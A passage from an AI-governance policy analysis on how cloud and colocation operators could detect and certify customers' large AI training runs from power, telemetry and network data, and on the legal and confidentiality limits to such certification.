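Power use is a subtler signal of training. Over hours, a training run draws power steadily because its chips always have more data to process, whereas the power used to serve users rises and falls with demand. Within each second, however, the power drawn by training fluctuates. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on published measurements in which calculation fills 55 to 80 percent of each step and power then drops by about 30 percent while the chips synchronize. Because all the chips pause together, the building's power use swings about once a second. The power drawn by chips serving users also fluctuates, but on separate schedules, so much of the variation cancels out.

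This difference already matters to engineers who plan power supplies. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers that found about 3 percent spare power capacity when machines trained models, because their power use peaked at the same time, and about 21 percent when machines served users.

Training software also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the half-finished model, so that a hardware failure doesn't waste weeks of work. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 0.8 terabytes as 16-bit numbers, and the working figures that the software keeps for each parameter usually take up more. An operator that supplies the storage would see bursts of writes of similar size at fairly regular intervals. Software that serves a model to users mostly reads it once, at startup, and writes little. Long simulations save their state too, so checkpoints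 help rule out serving but not scientific computing.

### What each kind of rental reveals

In a managed cloud service, the provider runs the system software and starts the customer's jobs. It can therefore read each GPU's built-in counters, which measure things like power draw, temperature and memory use. It also has records from its network switches and storage. Even so, the provider may not know how the customer has organized the work. Jiang and colleagues, some of whom work for Huawei's cloud business, say that a provider knows which machines each customer rents but not how many jobs the customer runs on them.

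In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets whole physical machines and installs its own operating system. The provider can read the chip counters only if the customer agrees to run monitoring software, and even then the customer could alter the readings. The provider usually still runs the switches and the power supply. Servers also tend to contain a small separate management computer that reports power and temperature whatever operating system the customer installs.

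A colocation operator sees the least, because the tenant owns the machines and usually the switches between them. The operator can still judge the scale of the work from its power meters, its cooling system and perhaps the network lines into the building. In one measurement cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, a server with eight H100s drew at most 8.4 kilowatts during training. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would draw about 21 megawatts before cooling. The operator could easily tell a tenant of that size from one running a few hundred chips, but would need to know the type of chip to estimate the number. If Crusoe, at Abilene, can see only what a colocation operator sees, its best evidence about the Astra run is the electricity that Oracle's machines consumed.

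| Signal | Managed cloud service | Bare-metal rental | Colocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of linked chips | Known for each customer, and perhaps for each job | Known for each customer | Rough estimate from power |
| Traffic between machines | Visible at the switches | Visible if the provider runs the switches | Usually invisible |
| Power draw | Each chip | Each machine or rack | Each rack, room or building |
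| Synchronized pauses | Network records or fast power readings | Network records or fast power readings | Fast power readings |
| Checkpoint writes | Visible on the provider's storage | Visible on the provider's storage | Usually invisible |

Most electricity meters are too slow for the method Kimpson and colleagues used. In their simulations, it needed a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it found only a third of the training runs. A meter that records consumption every fifteen minutes, as many do for billing, would miss the pauses completely.

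### Experiments on classifying work

Researchers began by trying to tell training jobs apart. For *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues ran 3,430 training jobs on a university cluster and published the labeled GPU readings. The task was to use about 60 seconds of readings to identify which of 26 types of neural network a job was training. The best score was 93 percent, from a random forest, a program that combines the answers of many simple decision trees. On the first minute of a job, the best score was only 83 percent, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data similarly. Every job in the collection was AI training, so the challenge did not test whether GPU readings can distinguish training from serving.

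Heim and colleagues cited later work on the same data that reached 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. They cautioned that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few hardware arrangements, and that real customers' jobs would be more varied. They also warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be far too high for an operator that has to report customers to a regulator.

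Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be distinguished from other work. They ran training, serving and non-AI programs, including simulations and cryptocurrency mining, on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Once a second they read nine standard counters, which puts no noticeable load on the chip, and they used a random forest to classify each stretch of readings as training or not. When they trained it on eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, it was right more than 99 percent of the time on undisguised work. An operator might therefore not have to retrain the classifier for every new generation of chips.

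Operators could use more detailed profiling tools, but Rahman and Tajdari cite one that increased running time by 1,200 to 5,300 percent. No customer would accept that on a $100 million training run.

Other researchers have worked from outside the machine. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They could recognize training mainly by the moment in each step when the chip updates the model. During the update, the current signal is quieter than in the rest of the step, probably because memory speed limits the chip.

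Kimpson and colleagues tried to detect training runs from the once-a-second swing in a whole building's power. The rhythm drifts because a hot chip or a congested cable slows every step, so they used a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves that follows a signal as its frequency changes. A simpler method that looks for one fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs when the rhythm was perfectly regular, but only 59 percent when it drifted slightly.

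The study by Jiang and colleagues comes closest to the conditions of a large commercial cluster. They used records that network switches already keep of which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. Their software puts two GPUs in the same group if they communicate, then merges groups that occupy the same machines, because traffic inside a machine never reaches a switch. They needed only one minute of records to group the GPUs.

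| Experiment | Source of the readings | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | GPU counters on a university cluster | 3,430 training jobs | 93% at naming one of 26 model types |
| Rahman and Tajdari | GPU counters, once a second | 1,404 runs on machines with up to eight GPUs | 98.2% at telling training from everything else |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one GPU's power cable | 930 five-second recordings | 97% at separating training, serving and non-AI work |
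| Jiang and colleagues | Network switches | A 2,880-GPU cluster, and five jobs of 1,024 GPUs | Found 19 jobs in the cluster, which staff confirmed; 100% at identifying how the 1,024-GPU jobs divided their work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power meter for a building | 200 five-minute traces of each kind | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |

The network method can show whether a customer's chips are training one model or several, which billing records don't show. An operator using it could count the chips in each job and calculate a separate maximum for each. Jiang and colleagues built the tool to find out why customers' jobs were running slowly, and had used it on a working platform since October 2024. But they tested it on colleagues' jobs in a cluster used only for training, and didn't test whether it could tell a training job from a large group of machines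 serving users.

A program that is more than 95 percent accurate can still raise many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly labelled about 3 percent of the 30-second stretches of other work as training. If an operator raised an alarm each time, an honest customer running a chatbot would set off almost 90 a day. It is more sensible to let evidence build up. Kimpson and colleagues combined the scores from successive five-minute windows and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

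Rahman and Tajdari point out that the same program can be set to be strict or lenient. A regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs, while a provider would prefer not to accuse paying customers. An operator that chose its own setting would probably make it lenient.

### What the experiments leave open

None of these experiments included a frontier training run. The largest jobs used 1,024 GPUs, about a hundredth of the number OpenAI reported for Astra. Companies keep measurements from their data centers private, so Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate theirs. They also had no real measurements to check their model of serving against.

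Size probably helps the operator, though, because synchronized swings grow in proportion to the number of chips, while independent fluctuations grow roughly with its square root. Ten thousand chips training together swing ten thousand times as much as one chip, but with unrelated fluctuations they would swing only about a hundred times as much.

Training is harder to recognize when it shares a building with other work. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a single job took 90 percent of the power used for AI. That fits a building full of one customer's training but not one that splits its chips evenly between training and a chatbot. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a building that runs both, where user requests get priority and training takes whatever chips are left. As its title suggests, the mixture evens out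 total demand, and a colocation operator sees only the total. A cloud provider could still examine each machine separately.

Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, so a classifier might mistake it for serving. It might also mistake other work for training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that running a finished model over a large batch of documents may produce a regular cycle like that of training, as may programs unrelated to AI. Their method detects only the cycle, so an operator would have to ask the customer what caused it.

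Customers may also disguise their work, and all three 2026 detection teams tried to defeat their own methods. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's program fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguises when these were new to the program, but it caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training on machines with several GPUs. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise kept 13 percent of runs hidden for a day.

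Disguising the kind of work a customer runs makes that work less efficient, however. Disguise reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, and the disguise that worked best against Kimpson and colleagues' method needed 93 percent more computation when they tried it on a small model. A customer using that disguise would have to rent nearly twice as many chip-hours, which would raise the maximum size of the work that the operator calculates from its invoices. These figures come from researchers who invented both the disguise and the detector, and a developer with a large budget might find a more efficient disguise.

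### What encryption and confidential computing hide

Ordinary encryption stops the operator from reading stored files and data in transit, but the operator can still record how much data moved, when, and between which machines. Jiang and colleagues' method uses only this kind of information, so it should still work when the contents are encrypted.

A computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the machine could copy the data at that point. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The main processor keeps the customer's virtual machine in encrypted memory, and the operator never holds the keys. Nvidia extended this protection to its GPUs with the H100 generation.

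*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines Nvidia's system from the position of a hostile operator who controls the host machine. The hardware encrypts data on its way between the processor and the GPU. The GPU must decrypt the data to calculate with it, so protection inside the chip depends on a firewall and on the difficulty of opening the chip without destroying it. The newer B200s that Asad and Grunseid tested also encrypt the traffic between GPUs in the same server.

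Confidential computing removes some of the operator's measurements. Nvidia's profiling tools turn off so that they can't leak what the customer is running. The customer's virtual machine also controls the GPU, so the operator would probably lose direct access to the chip counters. The provider of a managed service would then see much the same things as the provider of a bare-metal rental.

Under confidential computing, the operator would still know the number of chips, the hours and the power draw. Asad and Grunseid found that it left energy use about the same or slightly lower. They did not test whether the once-a-second pattern survived, but it probably would, since the chips still have to wait for one another. Gu and colleagues note that the operator could also still cut the customer off.

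This privacy slows customers' work. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of speed of 1 to 3 percent for well-configured serving and 10 to 13 percent for training on eight GPUs, all of it from encrypting the traffic between the GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably wants the loss to look small, although 10 to 13 percent is not small. On a $100 million rental, a loss of that size would cost more than $10 million. They did not measure the effect on traffic between servers, which a run with tens of thousands of chips depends on.

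### Evidence from the customer or the hardware

An operator could pass on evidence that the customer or the chips produce, instead of inferring from outside what the customer is running. Heim and colleagues suggested that confidential computing might eventually let customers prove details such as the type of training data without revealing anything else.

The proof would depend on attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about its condition. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it checks that Nvidia signed its internal software, and it can then sign a report that anyone with Nvidia's public certificates can check. The main processor signs a similar report containing a fingerprint of the software the customer loaded. A regulator could compare that fingerprint with one from a program it had already inspected. If the inspected program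 counted training operations, the customer could provide a trustworthy total while keeping its model and data private, and the operator would only have to forward the total.

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. A software fingerprint is useless to a regulator if nobody has inspected the software, and developers change their training software all the time. The evidence would also cover only the chips that took part, so a customer could produce a perfect report for one cluster and leave out another.

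The standard GPU counters could also become evidence, but Rahman and Tajdari list three protections they would need. The chip must supply readings that the machine's owner can't alter. It must also sign them, so nobody can replace them with readings from innocent work or replay old ones. Finally, the monitoring program must start in a form that an outsider can verify, or someone could swap it for a version that labels everything as serving. These protections would guard against a dishonest operator as much as a dishonest customer.

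A regulator could avoid relying on the chips by installing its own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe would make forged counters irrelevant, but it would require physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. A meter on the building's supply, as Kimpson and colleagues propose, is much less intrusive. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) examines whether simple measurements of timing and memory access could still reveal something useful in the worst case, where neither the GPU nor the computer controlling it is trustworthy.

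Most of this is still far from use on a frontier run. Confidential computing is commercially available, and attestation of a single GPU works. But Gu and colleagues could use only one of the eight H100s in their server at a time, because their system did not yet support confidential computing across several GPUs. By 2026 Asad and Grunseid could train on eight B200s at once, but a run with 100,000 chips would need 12,500 servers of that size. Asad and Grunseid assumed the system was secure and tested only its speed. Gu and colleagues tested the security, but Nvidia's public documentation was so thin that they had to work out the design from patents and experiments. They reported several security findings to the company. None of these teams built a system that produces a signed total for a training run.

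For now, the evidence a customer provides is mostly its own written declaration. Heim and colleagues describe how an operator might check it. The operator would list the few hardware arrangements it offers that are big enough for frontier training and collect readings from known jobs on each. It would use these readings to write rules or train a classifier, classify the customer's job, and compare the result with the declaration.

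Collecting the readings from known jobs is the hard part. An operator that has never hosted a frontier run has no readings from one, and simulated readings are a poor substitute. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar hardware pool their data. But the few companies that host the largest developers have the best examples, and those developers are likely to regard a second-by-second record of a training run as a trade secret.

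## When does certifying a customer's training breach confidentiality?

An operator can breach a customer's confidentiality without accessing its code, data or weights. In the United States, a federal statute bars many cloud providers from voluntarily giving the government even a customer's name, and a developer may have good commercial reasons to hide how much computing it has bought. The risk depends on what the operator certifies. The table lists information from least to most sensitive, using the customer with 20,000 H100s as the example.

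| Kind of information | What the operator might certify | What the authority would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | It checked the customer's name and owners | Who rents the chips and who controls that company |
| Amount of compute | The customer could have performed at most 1.5 × 10^26 operations | The scale of the project and roughly what it cost |
| Type of work | The customer trained one model from March to May | What the developer is working on and when it might finish |
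| Content | The training data included no virus genomes | Something about the data, code or weights themselves |

Certifying customers' names and chip-hours mostly means passing on records the operator already holds. An operator would have to study telemetry or question the customer to certify the type of work. It would have to inspect files it has promised not to open, or rely on the customer's word, to certify content. These more sensitive certificates therefore disclose information twice, first to the operator and then to the authority. A certificate about the operator's own procedures, like most of the yearly form in the 2024 cloud proposal, discloses very little about any particular customer.

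### What the actual rules ask for

Four American rules and bills show how far legislators and agencies have tried to go. Only the two export rules are in force.

| Rule | Identity | Amount of compute | Type of work | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 cloud proposal | Foreign customers and their owners | Estimated operations in a training run | Training, with start and end dates | None, but how the developer protects its weights, and past breaches |
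| California's SB 1047 | Records kept for the Attorney General | Whether the customer used enough to train a covered model | Whether the customer intended to train one | None |
| January 2026 rule on H200s | Remote users in eight named places | None | No military, intelligence or weapons use | None, but limits on who may receive trained weights |
| November 2026 rule on rented computing | Customers' ownership, given to the chip supplier | Capacity available to restricted companies | Only if the exporter relies on the exception for recommender systems | None |

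Nobody has proposed making operators hand over code, data or weights. The 2024 proposal went furthest, because it covered a developer's record of security breaches, which would embarrass the developer if made public and help anyone planning another attack. The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by requiring the developer to notify the Commission, so the operator has nothing to disclose.

### What cloud contracts promise

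Standard cloud contracts protect customers' content much better than their usage records. Amazon's customer agreement bars the company from looking at or using what customers put on its cloud, except to provide the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Microsoft's data protection terms also allow disclosures that the law requires, but commit Microsoft to try to send the government to the customer first.

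Under these exceptions, an operator obeying a statutory duty to certify would probably not breach its contract. The exceptions do not cover voluntary schemes, so if an agency merely invited operators to send it certificates, an operator that accepted would need each customer's permission to disclose anything the contract kept confidential.

Under these contracts, customer names, invoices and chip-hours generally don't count as content. But a developer renting a whole campus negotiates its own terms and has good reason to include a confidentiality clause that covers this information. The Malaysian operators who couldn't tell their government about Chinese customers reportedly had such clauses.

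### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is a harder obstacle for American cloud providers. Voci, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in 2024, told the Commerce Department that it had to explain how its reports on training runs were compatible with this law. Otherwise, he warned, providers would face "tremendous legal uncertainty".

Section 2702 of the U.S. Code, *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, bars a company that offers remote computing to the public from knowingly giving a government agency any record or other information about a customer. A separate clause bars it from giving customers' content to anyone. Both have exceptions, including for customer consent and for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury.

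The Act covers companies that sell storage or processing to the public over a network, which includes cloud providers that rent out GPUs. It probably doesn't cover a colocation operator like Crusoe, which supplies a building. An operator that built a campus for a single developer could try to argue that it wasn't serving the public, but Oracle would struggle to do so because it sells its cloud to anyone.

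The government can still compel disclosure under section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, through a process that depends on the kind of information.

- **Identity:** an agency with statutory power to issue subpoenas can get a customer's name, address, network addresses and means of payment. The list doesn't include the customer's owners, whom every know-your-customer proposal wants to identify.
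- **Amount of compute:** the same subpoena covers session times, length of service and "types of service utilized". The number of chips isn't clearly on the list, and chip-hours are hard to calculate without it.
- **Type of work:** telemetry isn't on the list, so the agency would need a warrant, a court order or the customer's consent.
- **Content:** the agency needs a warrant, or else a subpoena or court order with notice to the customer.

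To get a court order, the agency must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. It could not meet that test for a yearly certificate about a law-abiding customer. The whole section is written for investigators' requests about a particular customer, whereas a certification duty would cover every customer above a threshold.

Relying on section 2703(e) to justify the reports would be risky for a provider. That section protects providers from lawsuits when they disclose information under a court order, a subpoena or "statutory authorization", and a government lawyer might argue that a regulation based on a statute qualifies. But the phrase appears only in the part about lawsuits, not in the list of ways to obtain customer records.

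Congress could remove the obstacle by amending the Act. It has already done so for child sexual abuse material. Providers must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and section 2702 contains matching exceptions for those reports. Congress could pair a certification duty with a similar exception for compute records. A state can't override a federal statute, so California's Attorney General would probably have needed a subpoena for the basic records that SB 1047 made operators keep, and a warrant or consent for much of the rest.

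San Francisco subpoenaed the rental site HomeAway for specific information about hosts and bookings. According to a Justia case summary, a California appeal court upheld the subpoena because the city had used a procedure the Stored Communications Act allows and had not asked for customers' communications.

New York City went much further, with an ordinance requiring Airbnb and its competitors to send the city details of every host and booking each month. A federal court blocked the ordinance in January 2019 under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. The court relied on the companies' own privacy rather than their users'. The judge reasoned that a platform keeps such records from its rivals and protects them to keep its customers' trust (*Fourth Amendment Limits NYC's Demands for Airbnb Customer Records*, Eric Goldman's blog). The companies' claim under the Stored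 Communications Act did not meet the standard for an injunction (Data Protection Report, 2019).

Cloud providers could say the same about their records. But New York wanted data on an industry in which Airbnb alone had handled more than 700,000 bookings in 2016, and it had no reason to suspect most of the hosts. A duty to certify the compute of a dozen very large customers would be far narrower. The court also objected that companies could not challenge the demand before handing over the records. A legislature could easily fix that by giving operators and customers time to object.

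The November 2026 export rule largely avoids this problem. A data center gives information about its customers to the company selling it chips, and section 2702 lets a provider give customer records, though not content, to anyone outside government. The chip supplier keeps the information and must be able to produce it for BIS. Nvidia, for example, doesn't rent computing to the data center's customers, so the Act doesn't restrict what it says about them. BIS may not have planned this, but the rule gives it a way to get customer information that the Commerce Department lacked in 2024.

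### Trade secrets and European law

Trade-secret law gives developers only limited protection against certification. In the United States, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The total compute of an unannounced training run could easily qualify, but an operator that discloses it because a statute requires it to has not misappropriated it. The developer's remaining protection is that federal officials commit a crime if they reveal trade secrets without authority, and that agencies can refuse to release confidential business information to the public.

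European law protects the developer more when the demand comes from outside the EU. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, a disclosure is lawful if EU law or a member state's law requires or allows it. An American statute is neither, so an operator obeying one in Europe would need another justification, such as the developer's consent.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, similarly lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation only if the obligation arises under EU or member-state law. The GDPR protects data about people, so it doesn't cover a company's compute total, but it does cover identity checks because they collect the names and home addresses of owners and staff. Voci pointed out that privacy laws may also cover email and IP addresses, both of which the 2024 proposal called for collecting. An American operator could perhaps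 rely on its legitimate interest in obeying American law, but a European regulator might disagree.

Compute totals fall under the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. Article 32 requires cloud providers to take adequate measures to stop foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if handing it over would conflict with EU or national law. A foreign agency's order has force if an international agreement supports it. Without such an agreement, the provider may comply only if the order gives reasons, is specific and proportionate, and can be challenged in a foreign court that can take European interests into account. The provider must then hand over as little as possible.

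A warrant naming one suspected company might pass this test. A law requiring certificates about every large customer would be less likely to pass, because it would be general and wouldn't depend on suspicion. Operators could dispute whether Article 32 covers their own invoices as well as customers' files. A drafter would be safest assuming that it covers both.

### Operators that compete with their customers

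Some developers worry more about disclosing information to the operator than to a government, because the operator may compete with them or invest in their rivals. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and trains its own models. OpenAI has rented computing from Google, whose Gemini models compete with OpenAI's.

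There seems to be no public case of a cloud provider using a customer's training records to compete with that customer. In the nearest precedent, the European Commission took the preliminary view in 2020 that Amazon was using private data about independent sellers on its marketplace to guide its own retail business. Amazon disagreed, but in 2022 it made a binding commitment not to use such data that way.

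A compute figure would give a rival only a crude guess at a model's size and training data. Suppose the rival learned that a developer had used 6 × 10^25 operations. If it used the approximation of six operations per parameter per token and assumed about 20 tokens per parameter, a well-known rule of thumb from 2022, it would guess that the model had about 700 billion parameters and had trained on 14 trillion tokens. The same method applied to Llama 3.1 405B gives about 560 billion parameters, nearly 40 percent too many. The guess would be worse for a model that had learned mostly by reinforcement learning.

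The dates would probably be more useful to a rival. If it knew that a competitor's largest run would finish in May, it could bring forward its own release or time a price cut. It could also estimate the budget, since 20,000 H100s for 90 days is 43 million chip-hours, or about $86 million at $2 an hour. An operator already knows the size of the rental and can guess the rest. A developer that has not disclosed its plans benefits when the operator has to guess, and a duty to certify the type of work would oblige the developer to answer questions about it.

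The conflict could also lead an operator to refuse or delay a certificate. If a customer couldn't start training without one, an operator with a stake in a rival could stall by repeatedly requesting more documents in the name of diligence. A legislature would need to set a deadline and let the customer appeal to the authority. The operator should also have to separate the staff who handle certificates from those who build or sell its own models, although an outsider would find it hard to check that the two groups never talk.

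### The privacy objections of 2024

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition raised the broadest objections. It argued that identity checks would drive law-abiding people away from American services, and that people under repressive governments would suffer most because they depend on services that hide who they are. It also said that resellers guard their customer lists closely and would lose business if they had to share those lists with their cloud providers.

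The first argument is a good one against checking everybody who rents a server, but it has little to do with training, because people don't train frontier models anonymously to escape a dictator. The point about resellers does apply to training. Under the 2024 proposal, the American provider would have received the reseller's report on a customer and could then have approached that customer directly. The reseller could avoid this by reporting straight to the government.

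When the White House was considering the idea in 2023, Semafor reported that critics thought it could become a surveillance programme if the government did it carelessly. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, was more sympathetic. He said the government needed to understand what adversaries were building, but that the details would matter.

Foreign governments had a different worry, described in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing other countries' progress. France had already objected to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that helps American courts get data held abroad. Allison and Triolo thought that the French company Mistral AI, which rents large amounts of computing and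 had influence with Macron, might have influenced the complaint. But they considered the underlying concern reasonable because three American companies then held about two-thirds of the market for rented computing infrastructure.

Allison and Triolo thought American officials could reply that the rules would at first affect only the few foreign companies rich enough to train the most advanced models, and that most of the important ones in allied democracies had already promised to share information about training with the US government. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because a developer that shares information voluntarily can choose what to include and can stop, and it loses that control when its cloud provider does the reporting.

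Voci shared Egan and Heim's worry that customers would take their business abroad. He thought the rules would help local and Chinese providers and give European governments another excuse to require that data stay in Europe. His members sell cloud computing, so they had a commercial interest in this argument, but it is fair, and it grows stronger as other countries build more data centers.

### Ways to disclose less

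A regulator that only wants to know whether a customer crossed a threshold could ask the operator for a yes or no. The operator wouldn't have to disclose the size of the run, but the regulator would lose the most useful check on the developer, which is to compare its declared total with the maximum that the operator calculated. The regulator also couldn't add up the answers from different operators. If a developer rented from two operators and could have performed 8 × 10^25 operations at each, both could truthfully certify that it stayed below 10^26, although the total might be 1.6 × 10^26. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would catch this developer, but it would also name many others.

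Alternatively, operators could report the full figures to a regulator that had to keep them sealed. The figures would be just as useful to the regulator, but outsiders couldn't check its work, and the developer would have to trust that the reports wouldn't leak. A government office that held the size and schedule of every large training run in the country would be an obvious target for spies. Sealing the reports also doesn't satisfy the Stored Communications Act, which restricts giving records to the government even if the government keeps them secure.

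An independent intermediary, such as an auditing firm or non-profit body, could instead collect each operator's records, add up each developer's computing use across all operators, and tell the government only about developers above the threshold. This would catch a developer that split its run between two operators. It would also let developers answer sensitive questions without revealing the answers to an operator that competes with them. Section 2702 allows a provider to give customer records to a private body, so the intermediary might not need a new statute.

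The intermediary would need to be independent of the government, however. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children is formally a private non-profit, but in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) a federal appeals court treated it as part of the government for Fourth Amendment purposes because of the powers Congress had given it. A court could reach the same conclusion about a body created to receive compute records. Using an intermediary would also weaken the operator's certificate. If the developer's answers went to the intermediary instead of the operator, the operator could certify only the chips and hours used, and the intermediary would have to vouch for the rest.

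In American law, the simplest way to avoid a breach is to get the customer's consent, which the Stored Communications Act accepts as grounds for disclosure. A developer renting tens of thousands of chips signs a negotiated contract, and the operator could add a clause permitting disclosure of only the maximum possible compute. The regulator would lose very little by relying on consent, because a developer with something to hide would hesitate to refuse a clause that everybody else accepted. For American customers, a consent clause combined with sealed reports is probably the best arrangement available without a new statute.

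Consent has limits, though. New York's ordinance required platforms to get hosts' consent, and Airbnb's terms told users that it might share data with regulators. The court still held that Airbnb had not given up its own rights, as Eric Goldman's blog explains. An operator could therefore object to a bulk demand even if all its customers had agreed. A reseller's consent also doesn't bind the developer that rents from it, and existing multi-year contracts may have no consent clause. Under the GDPR, a company can't consent on behalf of the employees and owners whose details it hands over.

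In theory, cryptography offers the most privacy. An operator could publish a fingerprint of its records, a short code calculated from them, and reveal the records only if an investigation began. Anyone could then check that the operator hadn't altered them. The operator would have to mix a long random number into each record before calculating the fingerprint, because an outsider could otherwise try every plausible number of chips and hours until the fingerprint matched. More elaborate methods would let several operators prove that a customer's combined total was below a threshold without revealing their separate figures to one another.

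These methods prove that the arithmetic was done correctly, but not that the numbers were true. An operator that left 10,000 chips out of its records would still produce a valid proof. The regulator would still need inspections or trustworthy hardware, and such hardware is not yet ready for a run of 100,000 chips. The regulator would also lose the chance to notice something odd that nobody had thought to ask about.

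### A French developer and an American operator

Suppose a French developer rents 60,000 H100s in a data center near Paris from an American cloud provider. Suppose also that Congress has passed a law requiring American providers and their subsidiaries to certify the name and maximum compute of every customer above 10^25 operations, with an exception to the Stored Communications Act. The provider would have to give the US government a certificate for the developer, but the EU's Data Act would require the provider to resist unless the demand met the conditions in Article 32, which it probably wouldn't.

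French law adds a second prohibition. A 1968 law, often called the blocking statute, forbids companies to give foreign authorities economic or technical information that could harm France's sovereignty or essential economic interests. The developer's consent might settle the trade-secret question, but a private company can't waive the blocking statute, because it protects the state. It is debatable whether the size of one company's training run is an essential French interest, though the government might well decide that it was if the company were Mistral.

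In 2018 findings in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, Congress acknowledged that foreign law could forbid disclosures that American law requires, and pointed to international agreements as the solution. Under the U.S. Code, a provider can now ask a court to cancel a demand that would make it break the law of a country that has such an agreement with the United States. This procedure covers only the contents of communications, so it wouldn't help with a demand for a compute total.

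The provider would have to choose which law to break, and the penalties favor obeying the US one. If Congress copied the 2024 proposal, the US fine could reach twice the value of the contract, while the fine for breaking the blocking statute is about €90,000. Penalties under the Data Act vary between member states and might be higher. A sensible provider would still obey US law, as any sensible French developer would expect.

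The Stored Communications Act's limits on giving customer records to governments cover only American federal, state and local agencies, so a provider apparently may give records, though not content, to a foreign government. If France demanded certificates about every large training run in the country, an American developer renting computing power there might have less protection from the French authorities than from American ones.

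To avoid conflicting demands, Allison and Triolo suggest that each developer report to its own government and that governments share selected information under agreed criteria. American cloud providers would confirm only that the developer had given notice. The French developer would thus report its run to Paris, and the provider would tell Washington that it had done so. Washington would not get the compute figure unless Paris chose to share it, and would have to trust France's check of a French company. Allison and Triolo concede that governments would need another answer for developers in countries outside the arrangement. Until there is one, a provider that wanted to avoid breaking any country's law would have to turn such customers away.

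## What could an operator's executive truthfully sign?

If Congress or the customer waived confidentiality so that the operator could tell the authority everything it knows, an executive could truthfully sign a statement about the operator's own records and a carefully worded one about what its staff looked for, but could not honestly vouch that a customer obeyed the law.

Suppose the earlier customer, which rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days, has told the operator that it does scientific computing. The table lists five statements an authority might want, from least to most ambitious.

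| Statement | Evidence the signer would have | Who else holds evidence |
|---|---|---|
| We carried out our customer checks | Identity and ownership documents, and notes of who checked them | The customer and company registries |
| We supplied 20,000 H100s for 90 days | The contract, the invoices and the log of assigned machines | The customer, which has the same invoices |
| The customer's maximum possible compute was above (or below) the threshold | The same records, and the chip's published peak speed | Anyone with the invoices |
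| We found no sign of undeclared training | Whatever telemetry the operator collected | The customer, which knows the answer |
| The customer's training complied with the rules | The customer's word | The customer, and perhaps its auditor or regulator |

The statement about customer checks stays true even if the customer fooled the operator with forged papers, because it describes only what the operator's staff did. An executive could test it by reviewing a sample of files.

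The statement about supply is nearly as safe. Top officers of a listed company like Oracle already certify its accounts, which include what customers paid for computing. The form would still need to specify details such as whether to count chips that broke down and sat idle. A colocation operator usually couldn't sign this statement, but could certify the power and space it supplied to a tenant.

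The maximum needs more careful wording. For this customer it is 1.5 × 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Describing it as "above 10^26" would be true but would sound like an accusation against a customer that probably did much less. An executive can be more definite about a smaller customer, such as one that rented 5,000 H100s for the same 90 days, which could not have reached 10^26 operations on them in either format. The certificate would have to say "on our chips", since the customer may have rented others elsewhere.

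"We found no sign of undeclared training" is a poor statement to certify, because an operator that measures nothing can truthfully sign it every year. An operator that monitors closely can rarely sign it, since detection programs can raise dozens of false alarms a day even when a customer is only running a chatbot. The executive could better certify what the staff measured, how often, and whether any alarm remains unexplained. That statement could still be true if a customer had successfully disguised a training run, so the authority should not treat it as proof that no undeclared training took place.

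To certify compliance, the executive would need to know the customer's total training compute, including compute used for work such as generating synthetic data that was later discarded, and whether the customer had made every notification the law required. The executive could truthfully sign only a statement that the customer said it had complied, which is no more reliable than the customer's own claim.

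### What the signer must have known

Whether signing a false certificate is an offence depends on what the law requires the signer to have known or believed.

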